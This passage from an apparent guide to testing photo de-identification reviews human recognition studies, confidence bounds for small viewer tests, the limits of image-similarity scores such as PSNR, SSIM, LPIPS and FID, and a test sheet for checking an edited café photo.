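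Other studies need the same correction for guessing. In *Privacy-preserving Optics for Enhancing Protection in Face De-identification* (2024), 106 people tried to pick the original of a newly generated face from five photos, and 91.82 percent failed. Guessing alone would fail 80 percent of the time. Since people did worse than chance, the new face may have looked more like one of the wrong candidates, which would protect the original person but could cause trouble for somebody else.

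Testers should also offer "none of these" as an answer, because otherwise viewers have to pick a candidate even when they recognise nobody. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) included this option alongside eight candidates.

### Why friends are a harder test

Volunteers in a matching test usually compare unfamiliar faces, whereas a friend has years of memories to draw on. Bruña, Vaghari and colleagues (2022) gave the same test to both kinds of viewer in *Modified MRI Anonymization (De-Facing) for Improved MEG Coregistration*. Participants watched a rotating head reconstructed from a brain scan and chose among ten photos. The heads belonged to staff of a research unit in Cambridge. Fifty participants came from that unit and 41 from a centre in Madrid, where nobody knew the people shown.

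The colleagues did better, and they were more accurate the better they knew the person. Even after software removed the face from the scan, participants did better than the 10 percent expected from guessing. Bruña et al. found that people did better if they had already seen another version of the same heads, so each tester should see only one version of a protected picture.

Celebrity faces are a convenient substitute for friends' faces in recognition tests, but they may be easier to hide. In *Visual exposure to masked faces*, medical-style masks reduced recognition of famous people by about 16 percent and of personally known people by about 10 percent.

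People can sometimes recognise celebrities even when their facial features are hidden. In *Informed Consent In Facial Photograph Publishing*, Preston, Meng and colleagues (2022) covered the facial features of 20 celebrities with a black box, leaving only the hair and neck visible. Sixteen participants recognised 55.5 percent of the faces they could recognise without the box. They knew everyone pictured was famous and could guess more than once. Preston and colleagues argue that friends and relatives are in a similar position when they see a medical photo and already have a particular patient in mind.

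Some strangers are also much better than others at recognising faces. *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* reports a difficult test of matching unfamiliar faces in which students were right 73.6 percent of the time and a group of specially gifted police officers 90.3 percent. A test with students can therefore underestimate the risk to somebody hiding from investigators.

How the tester presents the photo also affects the result. In *Do You Know You Are Tracked by Photos That You Didn't Take*, 102 people looked for specific people in group photos, and they identified blurred faces more often than replaced ones. This was probably because the blur showed them which person to examine, and they could then use the hair and other clues. A tester who crops the photo to the protected person, or points an arrow at them, likewise shows viewers whom to examine.

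The woman can't ask the man's sister to take part, since that would reveal what the edit is meant to hide. She can photograph a willing friend at a similar table, apply the same edit, and show the result to people who know the friend. If 30 of them look at it and nobody recognises the friend, the true recognition rate could still be fairly high. The largest rate p that is compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

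(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.095, or about 10 percent. To bring the limit down to 1 percent, she would need about 300 viewers and no recognitions.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Showing 30 pictures to one acquaintance mostly measures how that person performs, and 30 people who look at the picture together may copy each other's answers.

### What the image scores measure

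Researchers often use computed scores in place of human viewers. The most common are PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID, and none of them measures whether a viewer can identify the person in the picture.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the average squared difference between corresponding pixels (MSE):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a closer match, but the score does not show where two pictures differ. Suppose a photo of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels contains a face 300 pixels square. If that face is replaced with one that typically differs from it by 50 brightness steps, the PSNR of the whole photo is 35.4 dB. A faint change of 4 steps to every pixel gives 36.1 dB. The two scores are almost the same, although only the first change makes the photo show a different person.

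SSIM is the similarity index that Fawkes' DSSIM budget is based on. LPIPS compares the two pictures' features in a neural network, and lower values mean closer matches.

For FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, a network turns each picture in two collections into a list of numbers. The score then compares the averages (μ) and the spread (Σ) of those lists:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

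where Tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix. FID can't score the café photo, because a single picture has no spread. It also doesn't match each picture with its own original. If a tool simply exchanged the photos of 1,000 people among them, the FID would be a perfect zero.

Quality tests treat a low LPIPS as good, but *SVIA* (2025), which anonymises street images, and *Seeing is not Believing* both treat a high LPIPS as better privacy. By that standard, damaging the sky in a street image would count as better privacy, even if the pedestrians were still recognisable.

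### How well the scores predict human judgment

LPIPS predicts fairly well whether people notice a perturbation. In a study for *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), people said whether two pictures were the same or different, and LPIPS predicted their answers better than pixel distance did.

A low LPIPS score does not prove that a change is invisible. *RAID* (2025) measured perturbations made to fool detectors of AI-generated images. With limits of 8, 16 and 32 brightness steps, the average LPIPS was 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40, and the average SSIM was 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47. The paper does not call even the weakest of these imperceptible, because a low score shows only that measured distortion is low. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that changes people can't see may reverse which of two pictures such a metric rates as closer to a third. A cloaking tool that optimises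 LPIPS, as LowKey does, might score well partly by making visible changes that LPIPS misses, so its users need an independent check.

A bad score can also be misleading. *Anti-I2V* (2026), a protection against software that turns photos into videos, had an SSIM of 0.80, the lowest of the six tools compared in its paper. The paper argues that the tool's subtle colour changes are less noticeable than the score suggests. This is plausible, but confirming it would require human viewers.

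Predicting whether people can recognise a face is harder. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) studied pictures that an attacker had reconstructed from data leaked while a neural network was being trained. For faces, people compared each reconstruction with the original and said whether both showed the same person. The researchers then ranked 14 networks by how much they leaked, once using people's answers and once using each score. For each score, the table gives the approximate share of network pairs that were in the same order in both rankings, calculated from the published rank correlations. A random ranking would get about 50 percent.

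| Score | Same order as people |
| --- | --- |
| PSNR | 78% |
| SSIM | 76% |
| LPIPS | 73% |
| FID | 55% |
| SemSim, trained on human answers | 85% |

FID was nearly useless for this purpose, and LPIPS did no better than PSNR, a much simpler measure. SemSim did best. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues both developed and tested it, but its lead is encouraging because they trained it on other kinds of pictures before testing it on faces. It may still not work on replaced faces, which can be sharp but wrong, because the reconstructions in the test were mostly degraded versions of the original.

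*Image Obfuscation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2020) compared five scores with people's judgments and the results of recognition software, then derived thresholds from the best scores. A tester who wants a threshold can use the same method. Without such a check, the scores are best for comparing two settings of the same tool on the same photo.

### A test sheet for the café photo

The woman should fill in the sheet using the copy she downloads from the social network, and note the date and the version of each program. For the tests on the man, she uses the photo of her friend at a similar table.

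| Test | Result | What a good result would justify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for her with the unprotected photo | Rank ___, score ___ | The recogniser can find her, so the next test means something |
| Search for her with the cloaked photo, on unseen recognisers | Rank ___, score ___ on each | These recognisers did not find her in this gallery on this date. Later or adapted ones still might |
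| Ask her friends who is in the photo | ___ of ___ name her | The photo still works for her friends |
| Ask other friends whether it looks natural, and herself whether she would post it | ___ of ___ say yes; yes / no | The change is acceptable. This is not evidence of protection |
| Ask people who know the stand-in to identify him | ___ of ___ name him | With 0 of 30, similar acquaintances probably recognise him less than about 10% of the time |
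| Search for the stand-in with several recognisers | Rank ___, score ___ on each | These recognisers can't link the edited figure to him |
| Ask people and text-reading software for the plate number, and check that the paint is opaque and part of the file | ___ characters read | Nobody can recover the number from the painted area. It may still appear in a reflection |
| Ask several multimodal models with web search where the photo was taken | ___ of ___ name the café or street | These models missed the location with these prompts. Someone who knows the street may not |
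| Compare the edited file with the original outside the marked areas, before adding the cloak | Changes found: ___ | The edits to the man, the plate and any signs left the rest of the picture alone |
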